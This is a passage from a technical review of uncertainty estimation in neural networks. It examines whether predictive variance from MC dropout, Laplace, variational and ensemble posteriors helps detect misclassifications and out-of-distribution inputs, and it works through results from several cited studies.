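Flagging the uncertain predictions would catch 80 of the 94 errors (85%), but would also flag 3% of the correct predictions. Only 21% of the flagged predictions would be errors.

According to Posch and colleagues, more than half of those 14 images look at least as much like the predicted digit as the labelled one. The model plainly misclassified the rest. Some apparent confident errors in any test set may be errors in the labels. Leibig and colleagues expected easy images with wrong labels to give "wrong" predictions with low uncertainty, and suggested using this to find the bad labels.

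With two classes, the interval rule calls a prediction certain if the lower end of the predicted class's interval is above 0.5, so the result depends on the mean probability as well as the variance. A probability of 0.52 in every draw would pass, although the prediction would be wrong 48% of the time. Probabilities spread between 0.6 and 1 would also pass, despite their much higher variance. The 14 errors are therefore cases where the draws consistently favoured a wrong label, and some of them may have had high variance.

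Posch and colleagues had to weaken the divergence penalty by a factor of 100 to make training converge. Däubener and Fischer found that a weaker penalty lowers predictive variance, so the full penalty might have produced fewer confident errors, but also high variance on more of the correct predictions.

An attacker can also produce errors with low variance on purpose, using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Däubener and Fischer attacked their own networks and compared the successful attacks with correctly classified test images. For the MNIST networks, the variance AUROC was 0.783 with maximum likelihood and 0.623 with variational inference. For the FashionMNIST networks, it was 0.551 and 0.367, so with variational inference the wrong predictions tended to have lower variance than the correct ones. Predictive entropy did little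 better there, with an AUROC of 0.373.

### A study with ten errors

Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, reported in October that uncertainty is related to errors. Their network sorts patients into five groups from twelve clinical and molecular measurements. The data are 1,000 public records, and the researchers could not confirm whether these came from real patients. They made 100 dropout draws for each of 150 test records and divided the records into thirds by predictive entropy:

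| Predictive entropy | Records | Errors | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 50 | 3 | 0.939 |
| Middle third | 50 | 1 | 0.878 |
| Highest third | 50 | 6 | 0.773 |

The highest third contains 60% of the errors. Keerthana and Hussain call this more than twice the 33% expected by chance, but it is 1.8 times. If each error were equally likely to fall in any third, the chance of six or more out of ten landing in the highest third would be

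Σ C(10, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(10−k) ≈ 0.08, summing over k = 6 to 10

That is weak evidence, and the lowest third had more errors than the middle one.

Their selective-prediction result is weaker still. They plotted the error rate against the share of predictions kept and found an area under the curve of 0.0662, which they describe as better than rejecting predictions at random. Random rejection would leave the error rate at 10/150, or 0.0667, on average. The gain is tiny because three of the ten errors are in the most certain third of predictions. Keeping only that third gives an error rate of 6%, barely below the overall 6.7%, although keeping the most certain two thirds gives 4%.

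The study grouped records by predictive entropy, not variance. Predictive entropy can be high even when the posterior draws agree, and aleatoric uncertainty made up 70% of the average entropy on these records. Regrouping the same records by variance would be easy, but with only ten errors the answer would still be very uncertain.

### Does variance add anything to the average probability?

Softmax makes the variance of a probability depend on its mean. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and m the average probability of the predicted class. A small change in z changes the probability by about m(1 − m) times as much, so

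Var(p) ≈ [m(1 − m)]² Var(z)

Suppose now that the logit variance is 0.25 for every input, so that it contains no information about which inputs are hard. Suppose also that the average probabilities are accurate. Here is an invented test set with two kinds of inputs:

| Average probability | Inputs | Errors | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9,000 | 180 | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.0144 |

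The mean variance of the errors is about ten times that of the correct predictions, and the AUROC is 0.81. This difference, which would look convincing in a violin plot, comes entirely from the average probability. Every input in a given row has the same variance, so variance can't separate the errors from the correct predictions within that row.

The simplest check is to compute a second AUROC on the same inputs and draws, using expected error (one minus the highest averaged probability) as the score. In the invented test set, this AUROC would also be 0.81. The comparison should also include the maximum probability from a single ordinary network, because it needs no posterior. Toure and Stephens cite Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), who found this maximum probability surprisingly effective at detecting errors.

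Variance can add information even when its AUROC equals that of average probability, because the two scores can detect different errors. A more direct test is stratification, which sorts the predictions into narrow bins by average probability and computes the AUROC of variance within each bin. If it stays near 0.5, variance adds nothing to the ranking. The bins have to be narrow, because a bin from 0.6 to 0.9 would still mix easy and hard inputs, but each bin also needs enough errors to estimate the AUROC.

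If the averaged probabilities are accurate for every input, expected error already gives the best ranking, and stratification should show no added benefit from variance. Consistent with this, Hofman and colleagues rank inputs by total uncertainty for selective prediction and use epistemic uncertainty only for OOD detection. Variance can help if the errors in the averaged probabilities depend on disagreement. For instance, an approximate posterior that is too narrow might produce some disagreement on a hard input, but not enough to lower the average confidence to the true accuracy.

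*Leveraging uncertainty information* reports a test close to the first check. Leibig and colleagues also referred images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which with two classes ranks images exactly as the highest averaged probability does. This performed about as well as the standard deviation. The entropy of a single prediction with dropout switched off did worse, and for mild disease it was worse than random referral until about 30% of the images had been referred. They conclude that the Bayesian approach was necessary. That seems right for their own networks, but the benefit apparently came from averaging over the draws, and using their spread gave no clear further gain. The ordinary softmax probability was a usable signal for an existing competition network that they also tested.

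An October 2026 study in biology allows a rough version of the second check. Shen (2026), in *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes*, trained networks to predict the functions of proteins from the way they interact, using 20 dropout draws. For each protein, Shen computed the loss, which is high when the network gives the true labels low probabilities. These are the rank correlations:

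| Layers | Entropy and loss | Variance and loss | Variance and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.300 | 0.492 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| 6 | 0.891 | 0.529 | 0.668 |

Variance goes with higher loss, but much less closely than entropy does. A partial correlation estimates what remains once entropy is held fixed. For the network with six layers it is

(0.529 − 0.891 × 0.668) / √((1 − 0.891²)(1 − 0.668²)) ≈ −0.20

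The corresponding values for two and four layers are −0.25 and −0.22. So among proteins with the same entropy, higher variance was, if anything, associated with slightly lower loss. The calculation is approximate because it treats the correlations as if they came from one sample.

Shen's explanation is that variance peaks near a probability of 0.5, while the highest losses come from confident errors. This can't be the whole reason, because entropy also peaks at 0.5. The comparison also favours entropy because, as Shen notes, the expected loss of a network with accurate probabilities equals its entropy. Scoring each prediction as right or wrong instead might narrow the gap.

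*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to using softmax probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. It argues that a softmax probability is only a point prediction, and that uncertainty should describe the spread of possible values around it. The paper therefore compares correctly classified, misclassified and OOD inputs by the variance of the highest predicted probability. This spread makes sense as a definition of epistemic uncertainty, but the averaged probability is still the more direct measure for finding errors.

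In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and sampled weights for a linearised version of it. Variance separated incorrect from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.842 when they varied all the weights and 0.823 when they varied only the last layer. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.015 and 0.025, so the two results are hard to tell apart, and the last-layer version was about ten times faster. However, the invented test set reached a similar AUROC with no useful disagreement.

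Wilson and colleagues also report results with mutual information on image data. These results help check whether the choice of score matters, but they don't test the role of the average probability, because mutual information and variance both measure disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 for mutual information and the standard deviation of the probability across test samples.

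Variance may help explain an error even where it doesn't improve the ranking. For any input and label, the average squared error of the draws equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If two draws give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared error is 0.41, the squared error of the mean is 0.25, and the variance is 0.16. Averaging the draws therefore reduces the expected squared error of a single draw by the variance. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that disagreement between ensemble members was also correlated with the improvement expected from a single larger network. High variance may therefore point to errors that a better model could avoid.

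A regression can test, without binning, whether variance helps predict errors. One first predicts errors from the average probability alone, then adds the variance and measures the improvement on new inputs. Shen used a similar design for a different score, the remoteness of a protein in its network. With entropy and several other properties controlled for, the score explained 0.37% of the remaining variation in loss, 5.6 times as much as randomly shuffled scores did. In selective prediction, a score of this kind lowered the area under the error curve only from 0.0405 to 0.0404. Variance could likewise make a statistically reliable contribution that is too small to change which predictions are withheld.

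## Is variance higher for out-of-distribution inputs?

Predictive variance is often higher for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than for in-distribution (ID) ones, but there are clear exceptions. One method had an AUROC of 0.95 when a network trained on faces received pictures of food, but 0.26 when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing. An AUROC of 0.26 means a randomly chosen picture of clothing had lower variance than a randomly chosen digit 74% of the time.

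### One score on many kinds of data

Both results come from Sketched Lanczos, a method Miani and colleagues published in 2024 to approximate the projected posterior's summed logit variance using little memory. Storing 100 of the weight directions that the training data determine would take 80 gigabytes for a network with 200 million weights.

The Lanczos algorithm finds the most important directions one at a time by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix of the loss. Sketched Lanczos compresses each direction with a random projection as soon as it appears and discards the original. At the end, it makes the compressed directions orthogonal. Miani and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the same score as making the full directions orthogonal before compressing them.

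With k directions, C classes and s numbers per compressed direction, the error is roughly √(kC/s), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 directions, 10 classes and 100,000 numbers per direction, the error is about 0.1. The compressed directions would take up 40 megabytes instead of 80 gigabytes, but the projection would also require storing about one number per weight.

The table gives mean AUROCs over independently trained networks. The last column estimates the share of OOD inputs a threshold would catch if it also flagged 5% of ID inputs, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread on some scale.

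| Training data | Network | Runs | OOD inputs | AUROC | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Multilayer perceptron, 15,000 weights | 10 | FashionMNIST clothing | 0.26 | 0.5% |
| | | | KMNIST characters | 0.42 | 3% |
| | | | Rotated digits | 0.59 | 9% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | LeNet, 40,000 weights | 10 | MNIST digits | 0.94 | 71% |
| | | | Rotated clothing | 0.74 | 23% |
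| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet, 200,000 weights | 5 | SVHN house numbers | 0.76 | 26% |
| | | | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.54 | 7% |
| | | | Corrupted photographs | 0.57 | 8% |
| CelebA faces | VisualAttentionNet, 4 million weights | 3 | Food-101 pictures | 0.95 | 75% |
| | | | Classes left out of training | 0.72 | 21% |

The standard deviations across runs were at most 0.05, so differences between training runs can't explain the gap between 0.26 and 0.95. An AUROC of 0.54 is only slightly above chance, so the threshold would correctly flag barely more CIFAR-100 photographs than it would mistakenly flag CIFAR-10 photographs.

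Miani and colleagues also trained Swin, a vision transformer with 200 million weights, on ImageNet with some classes left out. The AUROC was 0.83 for volcanoes, 0.57 for castles and 0.37 for odometers. These figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much each result would vary between runs. Still, they suggest that an average over left-out classes can hide classes that the score would almost never flag.

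### When unfamiliar inputs have lower variance

The low variance on clothing did not occur with every posterior. Miani and colleagues ran the other methods on the same datasets and gave each one enough memory for three copies of the weights. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Digits, then clothing | Clothing, then digits | CIFAR-10, then house numbers | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
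| Sketched Lanczos | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Laplace, low-rank | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

When the network was trained on digits, the diagonal Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble both reached 0.94 on clothing, while the other three methods were far below chance. The two Laplace approximations differ only in how they simplify the covariance of the weights, yet one generally gave clothing higher variance than digits and the other did the opposite. So the datasets and the architecture alone can't explain the reversal.

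However, the diagonal approximation had the lowest AUROC of the five methods when the network was trained on clothing and tested on digits. Someone choosing a posterior from the first column alone would pick the diagonal Laplace approximation or the ensemble, but both did worse than Sketched Lanczos on house numbers.

For the network trained on digits, flagging inputs with low variance instead of high variance would raise the Sketched Lanczos AUROC from 0.26 to 0.74 on clothing but lower it from 0.59 to 0.41 on rotated digits.

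The theoretical guarantee for the projected posterior doesn't rule out such a reversal, because it covers only the comparison with training images.

Results for the same pair of datasets can also differ a lot between studies. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.46 for telling house numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas the ensemble in the earlier comparison of scores had 0.868 with summed variance. The memory limit presumably allowed only three members in the ensemble that scored 0.46, and its network was small. A published AUROC for ensembles on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is therefore a poor guide to how well another ensemble will perform.

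### Near and far OOD on ImageNet

Near OOD inputs were harder to detect than far ones in the CIFAR-10 and CelebA results, but not in the digit results, where rotated digits had a higher AUROC than clothing. Near inputs should be harder to detect, because every draw of the weights can give the same confident label to a new class that resembles a known one.

In their *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues measured near and far OOD detection separately with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The near OOD images came from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure they contain no ImageNet class. Without this check, an ID image could be mislabelled as OOD, and a score that correctly identified it as ID would be marked wrong. The far OOD images were textures and iNaturalist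 photographs of plants and animals.

The benchmark uses other measures in place of predictive variance. For MC dropout, the mean-field variational network and the deep ensemble, the OOD score is mutual information, which, like variance, measures disagreement between draws. These three methods use predictive entropy for selective prediction. Each of the other methods uses the measure defined in the paper that introduced it, if there is one. A single network needs a different measure because its mutual information would be zero for every input.

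The selective prediction column gives the area under the accuracy curve, and the other two columns give AUROCs.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field variational network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
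| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

In selective prediction, a ten-member ensemble increased the area by only 0.008 over a single network, while MC dropout and the Laplace approximation reduced it. The ensemble and the Laplace approximation beat the single network by about 0.04 on far OOD inputs, but by less than 0.01 on near OOD inputs.

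Even with 100 draws per image, MC dropout and the mean-field network did no better than the single network on far OOD inputs, and the mean-field network was clearly worse on near OOD inputs. Having many predictions to compare was therefore not enough to produce the advantage on far OOD inputs, which depended on the posterior used.

Ensembles have a smaller advantage over a single network when the single network uses temperature scaling, which divides its logits by a constant fitted on separate ID data. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Temperature scaling gave more than half of the ensemble's gain on far OOD inputs and slightly beat the ensemble on near OOD inputs. Training an ensemble-based model on ImageNet took about 25 hours of computing, compared with about three for a single network.

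The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, then considers every probability distribution within these limits. Its OOD score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among those distributions. This score raised the near OOD result by 0.017, more than the ensemble had gained over the single network. Mutual information therefore did not capture all the useful disagreement between the members. Summed variance would be worth adding to this comparison, since it needs no further training.

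On CIFAR-10, the ensemble again beat the single network, with AUROCs of 0.901 against 0.872 on near OOD inputs and 0.928 against 0.912 on far ones. The Laplace approximation scored below both, at 0.868 and 0.901, so its advantage on ImageNet did not carry over. A ten-member ensemble that needs less compute, because its members share one trained network and differ only in the last layer, scored 0.502 and 0.498, so the disagreement among its members detected OOD inputs no better than chance.

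### Small training sets

With few training images, many weight settings fit the data, so disagreement between them might be especially informative. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with variational networks trained on 500 to 5,000 images, using 500 draws of the weights. They also measured mutual information rather than variance. Here are some of their AUROCs, with the softmax entropy of an ordinary network for comparison:

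| Training images | OOD set | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information | Bayesian network, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 500 from MNIST | KMNIST | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | KMNIST | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
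| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

On MNIST, mutual information beat the ordinary network's entropy by a wide margin, which was largest with the fewest images. It also ranked clothing well above digits, on the same pair of datasets where Sketched Lanczos had an AUROC of 0.26.

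On CIFAR-10, mutual information did worse than the ordinary network on all four OOD sets. Inputs that differ more from the training data are usually easier to detect, but mutual information showed the reverse. Its AUROC was 0.56 for textures, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes, and 0.78 for the similar photographs in CIFAR-100. Entropy showed the usual order with both the ordinary and the Bayesian network.

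Raina and Schmah attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the prior. Their MNIST prior was a mixture of two Gaussians for each weight, while their CIFAR-10 prior was a single Gaussian based on weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in architecture and data, and only one started from pretrained weights. Changing only the prior would be a much better test.

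Predictive entropy from the same draws beat mutual information in 14 of the study's 16 comparisons, including some not in the table. Much of the Bayesian network's advantage on MNIST may therefore come from averaging the draws, and little from their disagreement. Digits in unusual handwriting are fairly rare in MNIST, so including aleatoric uncertainty probably does little harm there, but it could do more harm on a dataset with many ambiguous images.

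### Slides from another hospital

In practice, OOD inputs often belong to known classes but come from a different place than the training data. Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) studied such a case with MC dropout in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. Their networks use stained lymph node slides to distinguish follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from follicular hyperplasia, a harmless condition that can look very similar. The networks classify small patches of each slide, and the predictions are averaged over patches to give the diagnosis. The uncertainty score is the variance of the predictions across dropout draws.

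In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained and validated the networks only on slides from a single hospital in Toulouse. The test set had 24 other slides from Toulouse and 24 from Dijon, where the laboratory prepared its slides differently. On the validation slides, the networks separated lymphoma from hyperplasia perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. This AUC measures diagnosis, not OOD detection. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.69 on the external cases, depending on the image resolution. The paper isn't entirely clear about which slides these lower figures cover, because it also describes the test set as a mixture of internal and external slides.

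A variance threshold of 0.03 rejected at most 10% of the internal predictions and more than half of the external ones. If the variances in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread on some scale, rejecting half of the external slides at a 10% false-alarm rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82. But there were only 24 external slides, so a 50% rejection rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 69%.

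The variance was much less useful for deciding which external diagnoses to trust. According to Syrykh and colleagues, accuracy on the most certain half of the predictions was as low as on the whole test set, between 63% and 69%. If two thirds of the predictions are right and rejecting half of them leaves accuracy unchanged, the threshold rejects two correct diagnoses for every wrong one. The rejection rate was still useful for judging the batch as a whole, since a jump from 10% to 50% is a strong sign that something has changed.

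The predicted diagnosis also affects the variance. In the main experiment, which used slides from both hospitals for training, the typical variance was 0.02 for lymphoma predictions and 0.04 for hyperplasia. The researchers had to remove 36% of cases to reach perfect accuracy on the rest when they used one threshold for both diagnoses, but only 23% when they used a separate threshold for each. For OOD detection, this means a clinic that sees more hyperplasia could get more flags without receiving any unfamiliar slides.

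The researchers also tested the networks on 65 slides of other small B-cell lymphomas, such as mantle cell lymphoma. The networks could only output "follicular lymphoma" or "hyperplasia", so every classification was wrong. Variance tended to be higher on these slides than on familiar test slides. Syrykh and colleagues conclude that dropout variance can be used to reject such slides, but they support this with density plots and give no AUROC.

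### Telling errors from unfamiliar inputs

In the lymphoma study, variance was higher for misclassified familiar slides, for slides from another hospital and for slides of other diseases. A pathologist can't tell these cases apart from the variance alone, yet they need different responses. The pathologist should re-examine a misclassified familiar slide, but a slide of mantle cell lymphoma needs tests for a disease that the network wasn't trained on. If many slides come from a new hospital, the network may need retraining.

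We can see why by comparing correct ID predictions, ID errors and OOD inputs. For an input with variance v, Bayes' theorem gives

P(OOD | v) / P(ID error | v) = (share of OOD inputs / share of ID errors) × f_OOD(v) / f_error(v)

where f_OOD and f_error are the densities of the variance in the two groups. If the densities are the same, the last factor is 1 for every v. Observing the variance then leaves the odds between an OOD input and an ID error exactly where they were.

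Suppose a threshold flags 5% of correct ID predictions, half of ID errors and half of OOD inputs, and the network misclassifies 5% of ID inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct ID flagged | ID errors flagged | OOD flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470 | 248 | 50 |
| 10% | 428 | 225 | 500 |

In the first row, a flagged input is about five times as likely to be an ID error as an OOD input. In the second, it is about twice as likely to be OOD, even though the variances in each group are the same.

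This overlap doesn't matter if the user would reject both groups anyway, but it does if the model classifies some OOD inputs correctly, as it presumably did with many of the Dijon slides.

ID errors also lower the AUROC for OOD detection, which counts them among the inputs to accept. Let e be the network's error rate on ID inputs. Then

AUROC = (1 − e) × A_correct + e × A_error

Here A_correct is the chance that a random OOD input has higher variance than a random correct ID prediction, and A_error is the chance that it has higher variance than a random ID error, with ties counted as half. If OOD inputs and ID errors have the same distribution of variances, A_error is 0.5. If A_correct is also 0.9, the AUROC is 0.88 for a network with a 5% error rate and 0.78 for one with a 30% error rate. A more accurate network can therefore have a higher OOD AUROC even if the variances in each group stay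 the same.

This affects comparisons between networks. With 500 training digits, Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network was 92.6% accurate and the ordinary one 84.2%. Under the assumptions just described, that gap in accuracy would produce an AUROC difference of about 0.03. The actual AUROC difference on clothing was about 0.3, so accuracy probably explains only a small part of it.

A second score can help if it differs between errors and OOD inputs. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained networks to sort galaxies into nine shapes and used four other groups, including irregular galaxies and mergers, as OOD inputs. Their IsoMaxPlus networks classify a galaxy by its distance from a learned centre for each class. The researchers report that OOD galaxies had high entropy and were far from every centre, while misclassified galaxies also had high entropy but were closer to the nearest centre. Entropy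 could flag both groups, and distance could help separate them.

However, this study doesn't test disagreement between posterior draws. Prakash and colleagues ran one version of their network 50 times with dropout and defined the predictive variance, but compared ID and OOD galaxies by predictive entropy and distance. The separation improved when they replaced the ordinary loss function with IsoMaxPlus, and adding dropout only preserved it. Their results therefore support using distance as a second score. Computing the variance of the 50 predictions for each galaxy would test whether predictive variance also separates ID from OOD galaxies.

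A robotics study does test disagreement. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) used networks called policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared the disagreement between two separately trained policies with a Gaussian process variance computed from a single policy's internal features:

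u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here z is the feature vector of the new situation, Z contains the feature vectors of the training demonstrations, k is a kernel that decreases with distance, K contains the kernel values between pairs of demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. The quantity is a posterior variance over functions of the features, so it does not involve sampling the policy's weights.

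The single-policy variance performed about as well as the two-policy disagreement at ranking tasks by how often the robot succeeds and at choosing which new demonstrations to collect. One version was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Unlike a single disagreement score, separate variances for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position could also show which input was unfamiliar.

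Keller and colleagues found that a score does well on the usual test for these tasks mainly by recognising which tasks have few relevant demonstrations. The test is less informative about whether the score predicts which attempts at the same task will fail, because the robot's success varies a lot even from the same starting situation. They also stress that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. To measure the practical benefit, they handed the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy and measured how much more often it succeeded. A score gains little on this measure by flagging situations that are unfamiliar but easy, or so unpredictable that the stronger policy fails just as often.

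## When does the approximation give misleading variances?

For the network trained on digits, one Laplace approximation gave digits a higher predictive variance than clothing, and another Laplace approximation of the same posterior gave them a lower one, so at least one of the two misrepresents the exact posterior. An approximation can understate the disagreement between networks drawn from the posterior because it treats the weights as independent, covers only one kind of solution, fixes the amount of randomness in advance or uses too few networks.

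### Independent weights

Suppose a model predicts f(x) = w₁ + w₂|x|, and all its training data lie at x = −1 and x = 1. The prediction at both places is w₁ + w₂, so the data determine the sum of the weights but neither weight alone. Give each weight a prior variance of 1, and take 100 observations with a noise variance of 1. The posterior precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, then has 101 in both diagonal entries and 100 in the others. Inverting it gives each weight a variance of 101/201 and the pair a covariance of −100/201, so

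exact variance of f(x) = (101 + 101x² − 200|x|) / 201

Mean-field variational inference replaces this posterior with independent Gaussians. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give the solution for a Gaussian posterior: each weight's variance is one divided by its diagonal entry in the precision matrix. That is 1/101 here, so

mean-field variance of f(x) = (1 + x²) / 101

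| x | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, between the clusters | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 1, at the data | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2, beyond the data | 0.52 | 0.050 |

The exact variance is about 50 times as high midway between the clusters as at the data, but the mean-field variance is only half as high midway as at the data. A threshold on the mean-field variance would therefore flag the training inputs before the unfamiliar ones between them. Adjusting the two weight variances can't fix this, because independent weights with variances v₁ and v₂ always give a predictive variance of v₁ + v₂x², which is lowest at the midpoint, x = 0.

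Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove general limits on the variance between inputs for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first limit is for independent Gaussian weights and applies to two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. The variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both cannot exceed the sum of their variances. If both have a variance of 0.01, the limit is 0.02, however far apart the inputs are. With MC dropout on the hidden units, the variance between any two inputs cannot exceed the larger of their variances. Both limits are on the network's raw output, so they apply to logits.

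The reason is visible in the last layer. If hᵢ(x) are the hidden activations and the output weights wᵢ and bias b are independent, then for fixed first-layer weights

variance of f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each hᵢ(x)² is convex, so between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Correlated weights would add negative terms, which can cancel the variance at the data and leave it high in the gap.

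Networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous variance function, even with independent weights, but training may not find the right one. Foong and colleagues compared deeper networks with a Gaussian process that matches exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Between two clusters of data, the approximations' standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and extra depth did not help. Even when training started from a nearly correct variance function, it removed the high variance in the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that converges to the exact posterior, agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, so the error came from the approximation rather than the model.

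Such errors can make the variance worse than useless. On a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 input variables, Foong and colleagues repeatedly added the training example with the highest predictive variance. After 50 additions, these were the prediction errors with one hidden layer:

| Method | Chosen by variance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 |
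| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The mean-field network never picked an example from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing examples by its variance worked about as well as choosing them at random.

One can check for this problem by removing a middle slice of the training data, retraining, and seeing whether the variance rises on the removed inputs. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) used a test like this and found that mean-field inference could fail catastrophically despite doing well on the standard version of the same benchmark.

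### A single mode

A large network's posterior has many modes, which are separate regions of weights that fit the data well. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), common variational approximations concentrate around one mode, so they miss the disagreement between qualitatively different solutions. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) hypothesizes that MC dropout has the same limitation, whereas members of a deep ensemble may reach different modes.

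Suppose the posterior has two equally probable modes, and the probability of "cat" has a variance of 0.001 within each. On a familiar picture, the probability averages 0.9 in both modes, so the total variance is 0.001. On an unfamiliar picture, it averages 0.9 in the first mode and 0.3 in the second, so the total variance is 0.001 + 0.3² = 0.091. An approximation that covers only the first mode gives a variance of 0.001 for both pictures, however many weight samples we draw from it.

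Refitting the approximation from several random starting points would show how much predictive variance a single run misses. The test compares the variance of the runs' mean predictions with the average variance within each run. If the variance between runs is much larger on OOD inputs, a single run misses most of the variance there.

Researchers can rarely compare an approximation with the exact posterior of a large network. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports that some chains in the largest Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment needed more than 60 million epochs on CIFAR-10, and that other researchers later questioned whether the chains had explored the whole posterior. The paper describing that experiment, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), found that deep ensembles gave different predictive distributions from the sampled posterior. Agreement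 with a deep ensemble therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that an approximation is accurate.

### A fixed dropout rate

The formula for dropout on a single weight contained the dropout rate but not the number of training examples. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extend it to a linear network with K units, trained to predict values with mean ȳ. With dropout rate r, the variance after training is

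K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

For K = 500 and ȳ = 10, this is 0.050 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. More data doesn't change either number, but doubling the network's width roughly halves both.

Verdoja and Kyrki then trained such networks on data with a noise standard deviation of 1 or 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the measured variance was 0.058 for the less noisy data and 0.076 for the noisier data. With weak priors, an exact posterior variance would have risen roughly a hundredfold. In a nonlinear network trained on noisy data with a constant average, the variance fell to zero if the last layer had a bias term. Training had set the weights to zero and the bias to the average, and dropout doesn't affect the bias.

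Dropout variance can fall with more data in nonlinear classifiers, as it did in the experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues. Retraining at several dropout rates, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, shows how much the variances depend on the rate. Resetting the threshold is enough if only the scale of the variances changes, but if the ranking of inputs changes, which inputs are flagged depends on an arbitrary choice of rate.

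Another check is to duplicate every training example. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that this leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and regularisation stay fixed. A posterior that counts the copies as new observations would narrow.

*Concrete Dropout* (2017) partly remedies this by learning the dropout rate during training. On data simulated from a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell.

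### Dropout across a hole in the data

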